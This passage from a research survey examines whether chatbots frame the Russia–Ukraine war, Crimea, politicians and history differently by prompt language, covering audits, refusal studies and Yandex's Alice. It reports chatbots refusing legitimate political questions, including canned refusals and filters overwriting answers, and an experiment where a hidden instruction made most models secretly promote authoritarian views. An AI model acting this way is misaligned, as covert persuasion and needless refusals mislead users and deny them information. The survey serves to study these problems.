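Changing the document would help separate the two explanations. A researcher could give ChatGPT similar lists of demands from other groups, such as independent Russian NGOs addressing the Kremlin, pro-Russian organisations addressing Zelensky, and French charities addressing their own president. If ChatGPT called all of them quasi-elites in Russian, its Russian answers would probably reflect a general style that casts suspicion on activists. If it used such terms only for groups that the Russian government opposes, state-aligned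 framing would be the better explanation. The researcher would need to run several conversations per document in each language and have the answers rated blind.

Another approach is to compare the model's Russian answers with two sets of Russian texts on the same subject, one from state-controlled media and one from independent or exiled outlets. This would work only if the two sets differ measurably. *Interpretable Computational Approaches to Propaganda* suggests that they do, at least on the war. It compares Russian Wikipedia with RWFork, an altered copy, using a measure called Kullback–Leibler divergence. Each word contributes

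p × log₂(p / q)

where p is the word's share of all words in Wikipedia and q is its share in the copy. A word that is equally common in both contributes nothing. Suppose "annexation" appears eight times per 100,000 words in Wikipedia and once per 100,000 in the copy. It then contributes 0.00008 × 3, or 0.00024, and the words with the largest contributions are the most typical of Wikipedia.

"War" and "invasion" were typical of Wikipedia. RWFork used vaguer expressions, replaced "occupation" and "annexation" with softer terms such as "entry", and dropped words that recognised Ukraine's independence. These differences resembled those between Russian social media and state media. All of these texts are in Russian, so the differences can be used to tell state-aligned wording from other Russian wording. Comparing wording may work less well on commentary about NGOs, where the government and its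 critics share more vocabulary.

### Measuring how close an answer is to each side

In *Propaganda Signals in LLMs*, Shabat, Guy and Radinsky (2026) also compare models' answers with reference texts, on a larger scale. They took neutral English statements about events in the war and paired each with a Russian-oriented and a Ukrainian-oriented text from news outlets and the messaging app Telegram. They then measured how close in meaning each model's output was to the two texts.

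Measures of this kind usually convert each text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings end up close together. To use invented figures, an answer that lies 0.30 from the Russian-oriented text and 0.45 from the Ukrainian-oriented one leans towards the Russian account by 0.15. The method can compare thousands of answers, but it may treat discussion of a claim as endorsement. An answer that rejects the Russian account in detail has to mention the same people, places and accusations, which can bring it closer to the Russian text.

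Shabat and colleagues also sorted their findings into five categories: narrative framing, emotional manipulation, the credibility of sources, social pressure and identity, and place names. Place names are the easiest to check. For example, Ukraine uses the name Bakhmut for a city that Russia captured in 2023, while Russian officials use its Soviet-era name, Artyomovsk.

Each model had its own leaning and mix of techniques, which persisted when the researchers changed the prompts. Standard tests of factual accuracy did not detect them. This supports Smirnov's distinction between facts and framing with a broader set of events and models, but it does not support Smirnov's claim about language, because the event statements were in English and the main differences were between models. Repeating the test with the same statements in Russian would show whether a model's leaning changes with the prompt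 language.

### Ukrainian is not a substitute for English

Smirnov did not test ChatGPT in English, so the experiment cannot show how Russian answers differ from English ones. An English analysis might have resembled the Ukrainian one, which would make the Russian one unusual, but it might equally have fallen halfway between the two or closer to the Russian. This last outcome is plausible because ratings of the war in Chupilkin's audit were near the international average in Russian and extreme in Ukrainian.

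Samokhodskyi's Policy Genome audit, *Auditing AI in the Age of Conflict and Propaganda*, does include English, along with Russian and Ukrainian. It was designed to check the models' answers for accuracy, tone and propaganda. DeepSeek answered accurately in English and Ukrainian but used Kremlin terms such as "coup" and "special military operation" in 29% of its Russian answers, according to an article for the European Leadership Network, a security think tank. The Western models did not endorse propaganda outright in any of the three languages.

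The DeepSeek result is better evidence of state-aligned framing than the word "quasi-elite", because exiled Russian outlets generally call the war a war. But the audit had only seven questions, so 29% means two answers. The result is also weak evidence about ChatGPT, whose Russian analysis of the 2019 statement was hostile to the signatories but didn't use the Kremlin's most recognisable terms.

An English answer would not be a neutral standard either. In *On the Ideological Biases of Generative AI*, Baysha and Trofimov argue that ChatGPT presents a West-centred account of Ukraine's 2014 revolution and the conflict with Russia as if it were neutral. They work in Moscow, where scholars risk prosecution if they publish criticism of the war. Smirnov similarly traces the Ukrainian answer's talk of watchdogs and restraint from below to a liberal tradition that favours a strong role for civil society.

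Smirnov also considers whether ChatGPT was adapting its answers to its readers, as a good translator might. That would require information about who they are, and the language of a question is a poor guide, since even Ukraine's president, Zelensky, grew up speaking Russian.

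## Does the difference extend to borders, history and political leaders?

The war has produced a great deal of partisan text since 2022, so a language gap on that subject could come from wartime coverage. Tests on other subjects suggest that the gap is broader, but this evidence is older and more limited. An early version of GPT-4 assigned Crimea to Russia when asked in Russian and to Ukraine when asked in Ukrainian. In a study of several thousand political figures, models asked in Russian gave relatively favourable descriptions of people who were friendly to Russia or critical of the West. One study of contested historical events includes the Soviet Union but does not compare prompt languages.

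### Asking about a territory in each claimant's language

*This Land is {Your, My} Land* (Li, Haider and Callison-Burch, 2023) introduced BORDERLINES, a set of multiple-choice questions about 251 disputed territories taken from an English Wikipedia list as of May 2023. A typical question asks whether Crimea is a territory of A) Russia or B) Ukraine, and the model answers it in English and in the main language of each claimant. The original paper reports 726 questions in 49 languages, while later work, including *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, reports 720.

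The researchers used Google Translate to translate the sentence template once into each language, then inserted the translated names. This keeps the wording constant across disputes. But Russian and Ukrainian nouns change their endings depending on their role in the sentence, so an inserted name can have the wrong ending. The researchers acknowledge this problem for highly inflected languages and rely on the models to handle it.

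They scored the answers in three ways. The results below are for the March 2023 version of GPT-4, which was the strongest model tested but is now long out of date.

| Score | What it measures | GPT-4 | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with a reference | How often the English answer names the country that Wikipedia lists as in control | 79.5% | 43.5% |
| Agreement across languages | How often two answers to the same question in different languages name the same country | 70.8% | 43.5% |
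| Tilt towards the controlling country | How much more often the model names that country in its own language than in the other claimants' languages | 21.6% | 0% |

The formula for the tilt is

tilt = (C − N) / N

where C is the share of answers in the controlling country's language that name that country, and N is the same share for the other claimants' languages. For GPT-4, C was 76.9% and N was 63.2%. The difference of 13.7 points is a little over a fifth of N. Territories without a single controlling country, 90 of the 251, count only towards agreement across languages.

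Crimea shows how the scores work. GPT-4 answered "Russia" in Russian and "Ukraine" in Ukrainian. The paper doesn't give the English answer, so this example assumes it was "Ukraine". It uses Russia as the reference because Russia controls the peninsula. The English answer disagrees with the reference, so it scores 0. Only one of the three pairs of answers matches, the Ukrainian and English ones, so agreement across languages is one in three. It would also be one in three if the English answer were "Russia", because that would match the Russian answer instead. The tilt can't be calculated for Crimea alone, since C is 100% and N is zero, so the tilt makes sense only as an average over many territories.

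The reference records who controls a territory, not who has a legal right to it. By that standard "Russia" is the correct answer on Crimea, even though the United Nations General Assembly has affirmed that the peninsula belongs to Ukraine. The question of whose territory Crimea is could refer to either control or legal right.

GPT-4's explanations suggest that this ambiguity matters. In Russian, GPT-4 chose Russia but added that other countries had not recognised the annexation and that many considered Crimea occupied Ukrainian territory. In Ukrainian, it chose Ukraine but added that Russia had annexed Crimea in 2014, which the international community considered illegal. The researchers had told the model always to pick a country and to explain only briefly, so it gave opposite verdicts despite citing much the same facts.

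By contrast, seven newer models sided with Ukraine in both Russian and Ukrainian in the forced choices on the war described earlier. Who was justified in a war may be less open to two readings than whose territory Crimea is. The newer models may also be more consistent. Asking current models both questions would distinguish these explanations.

*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* gives another reason why Crimea might be a sensitive subject. Its method selects a series of yes-or-no questions that best separate English-language articles by Russian state media from those by Ukrainian state media. For 93.9% of the sampled articles, the selected questions included whether the article described Crimea as part of Russia. Ownership of Crimea is therefore one of the clearest differences between the two governments' accounts, but this does not show that GPT-4 learned its answers from either.

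### How easily the answer on Crimea changed

Li and colleagues also instructed GPT-4 to answer as a UN peacekeeper, to answer as a citizen of the country whose language the question was in, or to reason from the religion and language of the population. The table shows its answers on the three disputes that the paper examines in detail. The Republic of China is Taiwan's official name, and the People's Republic is mainland China.

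| Instruction | Crimea | Taiwan | Golan Heights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | Russia in Russian, Ukraine in Ukrainian | Republic of China in both scripts | Israel in Hebrew and Arabic |
| UN peacekeeper | Ukraine in both | People's Republic in simplified Chinese, Republic of China in traditional | Israel in Hebrew, Syria in Arabic |
| Citizen | Russia in Russian, Ukraine in Ukrainian | People's Republic in simplified Chinese, Republic of China in traditional | Israel in Hebrew, Syria in Arabic |
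| Religion and language | Ukraine in Russian, Russia in Ukrainian | Republic of China in both scripts | Israel in Hebrew, Syria in Arabic |

With the plain question, the language changed the answer for only one of the three disputes, Crimea. Three hand-picked disputes are too few to tell whether this reflects a special problem with Russian and Ukrainian. Across the whole set of disputes, GPT-4 often favoured the country whose language it was using, including in disputes that don't involve Russia.

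The peacekeeper instruction removed the gap on Crimea and created one on Taiwan and the Golan Heights. It also required GPT-4 to follow the territory's internationally recognised status, which would be enough to explain the answer "Ukraine" even if the role had no effect. Yet GPT-4 answered "Israel" in Hebrew for the Golan Heights, which most countries regard as Syrian. Reasoning from religion and language reversed the expected answers on Crimea.

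Each cell is based on a single answer per language, with the model's randomness set as low as possible. The instructions were in English, and only the question was in Russian or Ukrainian. A user who typed everything in Russian might have received a different answer.

### Consistent answers can still be wrong

Aya, an open model covering 101 languages, was fairly consistent, with answers that agreed across languages 66.4% of the time, but its English answers matched the reference 41.6% of the time, slightly less than random guessing. One of OpenAI's GPT-3 models, text-davinci-003, was much more accurate at 60.5% but less consistent at 63.3%. GPT-4 showed the same trade-off when it reasoned from religion and language, as its consistency rose from 70.8% to 76.3% while its agreement with the reference fell from 79.5% to 70.8%.

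Closing the gap between Russian and other languages would not necessarily improve the answers. A model that gave the same answer about Crimea in all three languages would have no gap on that question, whether it called Crimea Russian or Ukrainian. A developer who trained only for consistency could get either result.

Somewhat newer models were still inconsistent. Li, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual Retrieval Augmented Generation for Culturally-Sensitive Tasks*, put the BORDERLINES questions to models including GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Command-R, first without and then with retrieved documents. Without documents, agreement across languages was 79.9% for GPT-4o, 78.6% for GPT-4o-mini and 64.2% for Command-R. GPT-4o-mini's tilt was 23.6%, about the same as GPT-4's, although the estimate was imprecise.

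All these averages cover disputes around the world, and neither paper gives a separate score for territories that Russia claims. That score would be useful because those disputes involve different pairs of languages. For example, if a model answering in Russian favoured Russia over both Ukraine and Japan, wartime coverage of Ukraine could not fully explain it.

### Portraits of political figures

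Asking a model to describe a politician is closer to ordinary use than forcing it to make a choice about a border. In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to describe 3,991 politically relevant people, including politicians, activists, judges and writers. They questioned each model in those of the six official United Nations languages (Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish) that it officially supported.

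The researchers first asked the model only to describe the person. In a new conversation, the same model then rated what the description's writer probably thought of that person, from "very negative" to "very positive". The researchers checked the descriptions against Wikipedia to confirm that they were about the right person. They ran all the queries in November and December 2024.

To find patterns among so many people, the researchers used GPT-4 to tag each person with political positions drawn from Wikipedia summaries. The 61 tags included support for the European Union and opposition to it. In Russian, the models described people relatively more positively if they were tagged as favourable to Russia or the Soviet Union, nationalisation or centralised power, or as critical of the United States or the European Union. In English, French and Spanish, the models were relatively more positive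 about people associated with human rights, equality and minority groups.

This is the broadest evidence that the difference extends beyond the war, but the results are relative. The researchers subtracted the average score for each tag and then for each language, so the results show which groups did better or worse than expected in Russian. They do not show that the models praised Vladimir Putin or even described him neutrally.

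The comparison between languages also uses a different set of models for each language. All 19 models answered in English, but only nine answered in Russian, and three of those nine (GigaChat, YandexGPT and Vikhr) were built in Russia. If these three gave a pro-Russian politician 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1 in both languages, and every other model gave 0.50 in both, the average would be about 0.57 in Russian and 0.53 in English, even though no model's score changed with the language.

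| Invented data | Russian-built models | Other models | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3 at 0.70 | 16 at 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Russian | 3 at 0.70 | 6 at 0.50 | 0.57 |

The average is higher in Russian even though no model has changed its answer. Buyl and colleagues acknowledge that language and region of origin are closely linked and that their effects are hard to separate. They have released their data, so it should be possible to compare the English and Russian answers of each of the nine models that answered in both languages. Until someone does this, the result is good evidence that Russian-speaking users would have seen different portrayals than English-speaking users across the available models, but weaker evidence that any one model answers differently in the two languages.

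Each model rated its own description in the same language it had used to write it. A higher score in Russian could therefore reflect more generous rating rather than a warmer description.

Chang, Weener and colleagues (2025), in *Do language models favor their home countries?*, asked models to rate leaders and countries from 1 (very unfavourable) to 5 (very favourable). In English, GPT-4o, DeepSeek, Grok and Mistral all rated Zelensky positively and Putin negatively. DeepSeek rated Putin and Russia higher than the three Western models did. The researchers also compared DeepSeek's and GPT-4o's answers in English and Chinese, but they did not test Russian.

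The Chinese results suggest that more than the language itself can matter. DeepSeek's ratings differed between simplified characters, which are standard in mainland China, and traditional characters, which are standard in Taiwan and Hong Kong. Both are written Chinese, so the difference may come from the places and publications the model associated with each script.

How favourably a model rates a leader may also affect what it accepts as true. When Chang and colleagues told DeepSeek and GPT-4o to hold a more favourable opinion of a leader, the models agreed more with flattering but false claims, such as that Putin rides bears. Nobody has shown that asking in Russian, without such an instruction, has the same effect.

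### Contested history, with no Russian comparison

Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025), in *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, tested which country's account of history the models preferred. They collected 109 events from 55 conflicts, including the Korean War and the Iranian crisis of 1946. Each event had a neutral description and two statements, each giving the view of a different country, chosen from the United States, the United Kingdom, the Soviet Union and China. The model judged each event three times, and each time it could choose either view, call both equally correct or call both wrong.

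GPT-4o-mini chose the American view over the Soviet one 76% of the time, and GigaChat-Max, built by the Russian bank Sberbank, did so 64% of the time. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick called the two views equally correct in more than half of its answers. The fourth model was Alibaba's Qwen2.5.

A preference for the American view is not necessarily a bias, since one side's account of an event may be more accurate. The researchers wrote some of the statements with the help of other language models, so the American ones may also have been more persuasive. The Soviet view of an event is not always the Russian government's view today.

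The original prompt labelled the two statements only "Position 1" and "Position 2". In further tests, the researchers added the correct country's name to each statement, and then swapped the names. The paper reports the results for the United States and China, based on 14 events.

| Model | American view, no names | American view, correct names | Both wrong, no names | Both wrong, swapped names |
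|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 81% | 71% | 0% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5 | 31% | 24% | 10% | 67% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 29% | 38% | 5% | 76% |
| GigaChat-Max | 71% | 14% | 0% | 14% |

Correct names had the largest effect on GigaChat-Max, which mostly switched to calling both views equally correct. Its earlier preference for the American statements was therefore not a fixed bias toward the United States. The increase in "both wrong" answers after the names were swapped is harder to interpret, because a model may be rejecting the wrong label, such as an American label on a defence of China's conduct, rather than the view itself.

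The published prompt is in English, and the results compare models, country pairs and instructions, but not prompt languages. They show that a Russian-built model does not reliably take the Soviet side when asked in English, but they can't show how it would answer in Russian.

Bladon and Bent invented disputes so that the model would not be judging real historical events. In one scenario, a military aircraft enters another country's airspace and the second country shoots it down, and the model must say which country acted more justifiably. They put different countries in each role. They also asked which country acted less justifiably, so that a model that merely preferred one answer position would give contradictory answers.

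The chat model from the French company Mistral changed most clearly. Its chance of choosing France rose from the equivalent of 19% in English to 61% in French. But the size of the change is uncertain, because the model gave only 9% of its probability to the two permitted answers in English, compared with 60% in French.

In Chinese, five of the seven chat models became more favourable to China and two became less so. All seven base models also became more favourable to China, mostly by small amounts. This suggests that part of the language gap may exist before fine-tuning, even if a model's strongest national preferences come later. However, the Chinese translations imitated the style of Xinhua, China's state news agency, so some of the effect may come from that style. A Russian version of the experiment would need scenarios in both ordinary Russian and the style of a state news agency.

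Much of the material for a Russian test on history already exists. The Soviet Union is one of the two sides in 65 of the 109 events that Salnikov and colleagues collected, and their dataset is public. Giving the models the same choices in Russian and English would show whether the language changes their answers about Soviet conduct abroad. Disputes between Russia and its neighbours would need new questions, for example about the Holodomor, the famine of 1932–33 that Ukraine regards as a genocide and Russia does not.

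## Do chatbots hold back in Russian, and do Russian-built ones answer differently?

Some chatbots have answered political questions in English but refused them in Russian. In *The silence of the LLMs*, Urman and Makhortykh (2025) reported that Google's Bard, later renamed Gemini, consistently refused questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian, even when Google Search could find the information. They put political questions in Russian, Ukrainian and English to Bard, Microsoft's Bing Chat, and ChatGPT running GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the results describe only past systems.

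Urman and Makhortykh compared questions about Putin's government with questions about the Russian opposition and about American and Ukrainian politicians. This helps distinguish a chatbot that avoids politicians in general from one that avoids Putin in particular. Bard's behaviour generally matched censorship guidelines issued by the Russian authorities, according to leaks related to the Russian search company Yandex. That does not show that Google used the guidelines, because any company nervous about questions on a powerful leader would avoid many of the same topics. In a later test, Gemini withheld more political information than Google had officially confirmed.

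The chatbots also made false claims more often in Russian and Ukrainian than in English. GPT-4 and GPT-4o made fewer errors, but showed the same pattern. Bard was more likely than the others to make false claims about opponents of the Russian government, such as Alexei Navalny and Volodymyr Zelensky. Russian state media publish mainly in Russian, so the errors in Ukrainian suggest that weaker skill outside English was at least part of the cause.

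Another early audit, *LLMs as information warriors?* (2024), counted how often chatbots mentioned the Russian perspective when asked about disinformation on the war. In 2024 Gemini did so in 33% of its English answers and 45% of its answers in both Russian and Ukrainian, so here too English differed from the other two languages. Gemini may have mentioned the Russian perspective without endorsing it.

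### Refusals across six languages

Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) studied refusals on a much larger scale in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*. They started with the descriptions of political figures that Buyl and colleagues had collected in six languages, and kept 2,371 people, mostly politicians, diplomats, activists and military figures. Of the 156,486 answers from 14 model versions, 3.3% were refusals.

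The researchers divided the refusals into three types that give some indication of their source. An error message in place of an answer suggests that a filter blocked the request. A canned refusal that repeats the same text for clearly different questions suggests that someone wrote it in advance and a rule triggers it. The remaining refusals vary in wording and probably come from the model's own training.

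By late 2024, there was little sign that leading Western models held back specifically in Russian. Most Western models refused at similar rates in every language. Claude and GPT-4o refused most often in Chinese, and Mistral in Arabic. Gemini with its default safety filters refused more than the other Western models, but mostly when asked about people from the United States and other developed countries.

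The two Russian-built models, Yandex's YandexGPT and the bank Sberbank's GigaChat, behaved differently from the others. They had very high refusal rates in Russian and refused most often when asked about people born in Russia. Both used canned texts. YandexGPT also refused often in Spanish, which is hard to explain as an attempt to protect a Russian audience. In *Censored AI*, the Lithuanian campaign group Respublica puts YandexGPT's refusal rate in Russian at 27%.

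Some of these refusals have innocent explanations. A model may have no information about the person in question. The model judge also made mistakes, such as recording a refusal when Gemini pointed out that there were two famous people called Michael Collins. But YandexGPT almost certainly had information about Hunter Biden, whose father was then the American president. When asked about him in Russian, it replied that many websites covered the topic and gave a link to a search page.

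Noels and colleagues also looked for omissions. They counted one when a model's description of a person left out something, such as a war crime, that at least 80% of the models describing that person mentioned. YandexGPT, Claude and Baidu's Wenxiaoyan tended to omit more, but they also wrote shorter answers. Most of the models used for comparison were Western, so the method may overstate omissions by non-Western models. The main omission results are for English answers, so they are weak evidence of what chatbots leave out in Russian.

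### Censorship or caution?

A refusal looks the same to the user whether a government demanded it or a company wanted to avoid controversy. Safeguards can also work unevenly across languages without any state involvement, as seems to be the case in *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (2025), which covers how chatbots handle elections. The share of prompts that triggered moderation ranged from 93% in English to 23% in Greek for European Union elections, and from 96% in English to 20% in German for American elections.

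*Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) tests why models refuse requests by removing only the political content and checking whether refusals fall. If they do, politics probably triggered the refusals, rather than some danger in the task itself.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, asked models for help with lawful, nonviolent political activities, such as organising a petition. They set each request in China, in a foreign democracy or in an invented place, changing only the city names and the word for the government. In English, four models from Chinese companies refused 86.1% of the requests set in China, 24.0% of those set in a foreign democracy and 28.5% of those set in the invented place.

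General caution cannot explain that gap, because a model that was only cautious would have treated the three versions alike. The gap does not prove deliberate censorship either. Four American models also refused more often when the setting was China, 22.9% of the time compared with 0.0% for the foreign democracy. A model might decline to help with a petition in Beijing because it has learned that organisers there can be arrested. Liu and colleagues could not tell whether the gap in the Chinese models came from developers' fear of regulators, from safety training that carried over to related topics, or from the training text.

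The study covers English, Chinese and French and includes no Russian-built models, so it offers a method for testing Russian but no Russian results. Deflections, such as directing the user to official channels, made up 23% of the Chinese models' political answers in Chinese and 2% in English. An audit that counted only outright refusals would have overstated how helpful these models were in Chinese, and a Russian test that did the same could miss deflections too.

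The country a request is about can affect whether a model refuses it, even when the language stays the same. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026), the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten commercial models to write flyers and poems critical of governments and leaders. The models refused 34% of the requests about countries with restrictive governments and 14% of those about countries with permissive ones. If a model refuses a request in Russian for a leaflet against a repressive government, the reason may therefore be the country rather than the language.

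### Seven questions for six chatbots

Samokhodskyi's Policy Genome audit of January 2026 tested Yandex's assistant Alice along with DeepSeek, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Its seven questions, asked in English, Ukrainian and Russian, were about well-known Russian narratives. They included who provoked the war, whether Ukraine staged the massacre of civilians in Bucha, whether it committed genocide in the Donbas, and whether it hosted secret American bioweapon laboratories.

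Alice gave the most extreme results. Samokhodskyi (2026) reported in *The AI lens of cognitive warfare* that in Russian it refused none of the questions and endorsed Kremlin propaganda in 86% of its answers. It claimed that Ukraine, backed by the West, had started the war and that the Bucha massacre was staged. In English it refused 86% of the same questions. In Ukrainian it mostly either refused or gave pro-Kremlin answers, according to Nilsson-Julien's Euronews article *Russia's war in Ukraine*.

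DeepSeek endorsed Kremlin propaganda in the two Russian answers mentioned earlier, and another of its Russian answers was misleading. The table shows how few answers these results are based on. Its last column gives a 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of underlying rates compatible with the result if the seven questions were a random sample of many similar ones.

| Result | Answers | Percentage | 95% interval |
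|---|---|---|---|
| Alice endorsed state claims in Russian | 6 of 7 | 86% | 42% to nearly 100% |
| Alice refused in English | 6 of 7 | 86% | 42% to nearly 100% |
| DeepSeek endorsed state claims in Russian | 2 of 7 | 29% | 4% to 71% |
| DeepSeek was misleading in Russian | 1 of 7 | 14% | 0.4% to 58% |

Relabelling a single answer would change any of these percentages by 14 points. Samokhodskyi also chose the questions to match established disinformation, so the results do not measure how often Alice repeats state claims in ordinary conversations about politics.

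Even so, seven questions are enough to establish that Alice behaves differently in Russian and English. It refused to answer six of them in English and none in Russian. If each refusal had been equally likely in either language, the chance of all six being in English would have been 1 in 64.

The evidence on DeepSeek is much weaker. Both of its endorsements were in Russian, but that would happen by chance one time in nine if each were equally likely to occur in any of the three languages. Its other answers may also have been less clear-cut than Samokhodskyi's account suggests, since Nilsson-Julien describes those in English and Ukrainian as mostly "fully or partially accurate".

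Repeating Russia's justification for the war as fact is stronger evidence of endorsement than using the official name, "special military operation". In *I tested Russia's AI*, Samokhodskyi writes that DeepSeek's Russian answers did both, describing the invasion as a "special military operation" to protect people in the Donbas and "denazify" Ukraine. But DeepSeek has also used the name while blaming Russia. When the Harvard-based project Russia Matters asked it in English in July 2026 who started the war, DeepSeek answered that Russia had, and that Putin had ordered the "special military operation".

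#### False balance in the Western models

The four Western chatbots answered 86–95% of the questions accurately, with ChatGPT the most accurate, and none endorsed propaganda outright. But in 5–19% of cases they showed false balance, presenting what Samokhodskyi considers an established fact as a matter of competing views.

These percentages match 18 to 20 accurate answers and one to four falsely balanced ones out of 21 for each chatbot, so they appear to combine the three languages. They therefore don't show whether Western chatbots were less accurate, or hedged more, in Russian. Some answers also seem to have been counted twice. If these counts are right, a chatbot with four falsely balanced answers also had at least 18 accurate ones, so at least one of its 21 answers must have counted as both.

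In the main example, Grok was asked who provoked the conflict in Ukraine. It responded that the question was "highly contentious" and that the answer "depends on one's perspective". Another model responded that a full understanding required acknowledging concerns about NATO expansion as well as Russia's actions. Samokhodskyi objects that courts and UN investigations have established that Russia was the aggressor, and that treating this as a matter of opinion therefore creates unwarranted doubt.

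That objection is strong when the question is who invaded whom. But "provoked" is less precise and could invite an answer about causes as well as blame. An answer can discuss NATO expansion and still say plainly that Russia launched an unjustified war. Asking "Who invaded Ukraine in February 2022?" alongside the original question would show whether a chatbot was hedging about who invaded or responding to the word "provoked."

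Grok gave a clearer answer about Malaysia Airlines flight MH17, which was shot down over eastern Ukraine in 2014. It reported Russia's denials and then said investigators had debunked them. A test that counted every mention of the Russian position as false balance would penalise that answer, even though Grok rejected that position.

### Where Alice's answers come from

Samokhodskyi recorded Alice's screen while asking it in English whether the Bucha massacre was staged. Alice first answered, accurately, that Russian forces were responsible. Seconds later, a refusal replaced the answer. This is strong evidence that the refusal came from a rule in the product, because the underlying model had already written the answer. A model that had learned only the Russian government's account would not have written it.

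According to Respublica, the replacement text said that Alice might be mistaken on some topics and that it was better to stay silent. Almost the same sentence appeared six months later in Russia Matters' *How Biased Are Chatbots on Ukraine War?* (2026). The project's staff asked five chatbots nine questions in English on 21 July 2026. Alice gave the sentence in reply to three of them: who started the war, who is responsible for starting it, and who is responsible for its continuation. Noels and colleagues call this kind of repeated wording a canned refusal.

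The first of the three refusals was in Russian, although the question was in English. When the staff told Alice to respond in English, it answered "Russia". Alice also answered the other six questions, and called the conflict a war, not a special military operation. A model that had simply absorbed state media would be unlikely to give these answers. A filter that blocks questions about blame but does not always work would explain them better.

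In May 2024 Valery Fadeyev, the head of Russia's presidential human rights council, complained that Yandex's Alice and Marusia, an assistant from the social network VKontakte, would not say what had happened in Bucha or discuss the status of the Donbas. Alexander Kraynov, Yandex's head of AI development, replied that avoiding the answer was the best option for now because a bad answer would probably have led to a ban, The Moscow Times reported.

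Fadeyev and other officials wanted chatbots to answer rather than stay silent. Igor Ashmanov, another council member, argued that a child asking about Bucha should get one account instead of two. Dmitry Medvedev, the former president, called the Yandex chatbot a "terrible coward" for avoiding questions about American seizures of Russian assets and monuments to the Ukrainian nationalist Stepan Bandera. The Bell's *Medvedev threatens reprisals against Yandex bosses over GPT chatbot* describes his criticism as a threat to the company's managers.

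By January 2026, Alice was answering all seven of the audit's questions in Russian, and its answer on Bucha matched the Kremlin's account. This sequence is consistent with the company changing its rules under political pressure, but a newer model or different search results could also have changed the answers.

The screen recording explains a refusal in English, but not the six pro-Kremlin answers in Russian. Those could come from the training text, fine-tuning, hidden instructions or Russian web pages that Alice retrieved. Samokhodskyi writes in the op-ed that the system "is programmed to hide" the truth, which fairly describes the overwritten answer. But Samokhodskyi also writes on the method page that the audit's goal was not to "prove intent or infer causality", and that limit still applies to the Russian answers.

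### Which chatbots people in Russia can use

People in Russia can use Alice and GigaChat freely, and DeepSeek is the main foreign alternative. Sanctions, other regulatory measures and Western companies' own geographic restrictions have greatly limited access to Western chatbots. Respublica lists the fact that YandexGPT works without a VPN (a service that hides a user's location) among its main advantages over foreign competitors. But the limits are not absolute. Fadeyev compared Alice unfavourably with ChatGPT, which he said had given both sides' views on the questions Alice avoided.

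For someone in Russia, the choice of chatbot may matter more than the difference between any one chatbot's Russian and English answers. A Russian speaker in Berlin can put the same question to Claude, ChatGPT and Alice, while one in Moscow may find Alice by far the easiest to reach. Samokhodskyi argues that Western restrictions leave the Russian market to Yandex and DeepSeek, and draws a comparison with the Voice of America, which broadcast to Soviet listeners during the Cold War.

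### Russian-built models without the product around them

Alice is one company's product, so its answers do not show that Russian-built models share a political outlook. *AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2026) tested 17 models for authoritarian attitudes, including four from Russia: GigaChat, YandexGPT 5 Lite, T-Pro 2.0 and QVikhr 3. It found that models from authoritarian countries did not give more authoritarian answers than models from other countries.

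The benchmark defines authoritarianism as submission to authority, strong attachment to traditional norms, and support for harsh treatment that an authority has approved. It includes statements from 15 questionnaires designed for people, 120 scenarios in which the model must choose how to act, and 1,000 realistic writing requests on political issues. In one part, the models discuss a statement, such as one calling for law and order instead of more civil rights, and three judge models rate how far the answer agrees with it. An answer counts as authoritarian only if all three judges rate it that way, and the researchers correct the totals for the judges' known errors.

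The Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT had the highest and lowest authoritarian rates of all 17 models on this part, at 79% and 15%. The American model Grok 4.1 and the European EuroLLM were both at about 52%. The estimates are imprecise, but the 95% intervals for GigaChat (52–100%) and YandexGPT (4–34%) do not overlap. Rates were much lower on the realistic writing requests, at no more than about 8% for any finished model.

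A model's country of origin is also less informative than it sounds, because some Russian models, such as Saiga, are fine-tuned versions of open-weight models. In July 2026 the head of Sberbank accused Yandex of building YandexGPT 5 on Alibaba's Qwen, which Yandex denied.

AuAu does not contradict the findings on Alice. Einwiller and colleagues asked all their questions in English, and in English Alice mostly refused to repeat anyone's claims, including the Kremlin's. Their questions concern general attitudes, and a model can express support for civil rights in general while giving the Russian government's account of Bucha. They also tested models without the filters, instructions and search tools of a finished chatbot.

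In one of their experiments, they added a hidden instruction telling each model to secretly promote authoritarian views, as a chatbot's operator could. Agreement with authoritarian statements rose substantially in 15 of the 17 models, all except Claude Haiku 4.5 and YandexGPT 5 Lite. A company can therefore change the political answers most models give without retraining them, and testing a model without the instruction would not reveal the change.

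The closest thing to a test of a Russian-built model on its own, in both languages, is informal. In *iva's shortform*, a user of the LessWrong forum put 21 politically sensitive questions to the open-weight GigaChat 3 in English and Russian, using Claude to write the questions and analyse the answers. In English, GigaChat refused two questions and showed no pro-Russian bias. In Russian, it refused three and gave pro-Russian answers to three. That is one answer in seven, compared with Alice's six in seven, though the questions and developers differed. Iva also tested Alibaba's Qwen on questions sensitive in China, and it favoured the Chinese Communist Party in 19 of 21 answers in both English and Chinese.

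## How much of the Russian-language training text is state media?

State media supply about 1% of the Russian pages in the open web corpus FineWeb-2, according to an October 2026 count in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*. The companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini do not publish their training text, so open corpora are the nearest available substitute.

### Counting pages by web address

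The researchers started from State Media Monitor, a database that assesses who funds, owns and governs a media company and who controls its editorial line. "State media" here includes the BBC and Germany's public broadcasters as well as RT and China's Xinhua. The researchers reduced the database's seven levels of control to two, controlled and independent.

RIA Novosti is a clear example of a state-controlled outlet. State Media Monitor's *Rossiya Segodnya*, a profile of the agency that runs RIA Novosti and Sputnik, describes the agency as wholly owned and almost entirely funded by the state. Russia's president appoints and dismisses its director.

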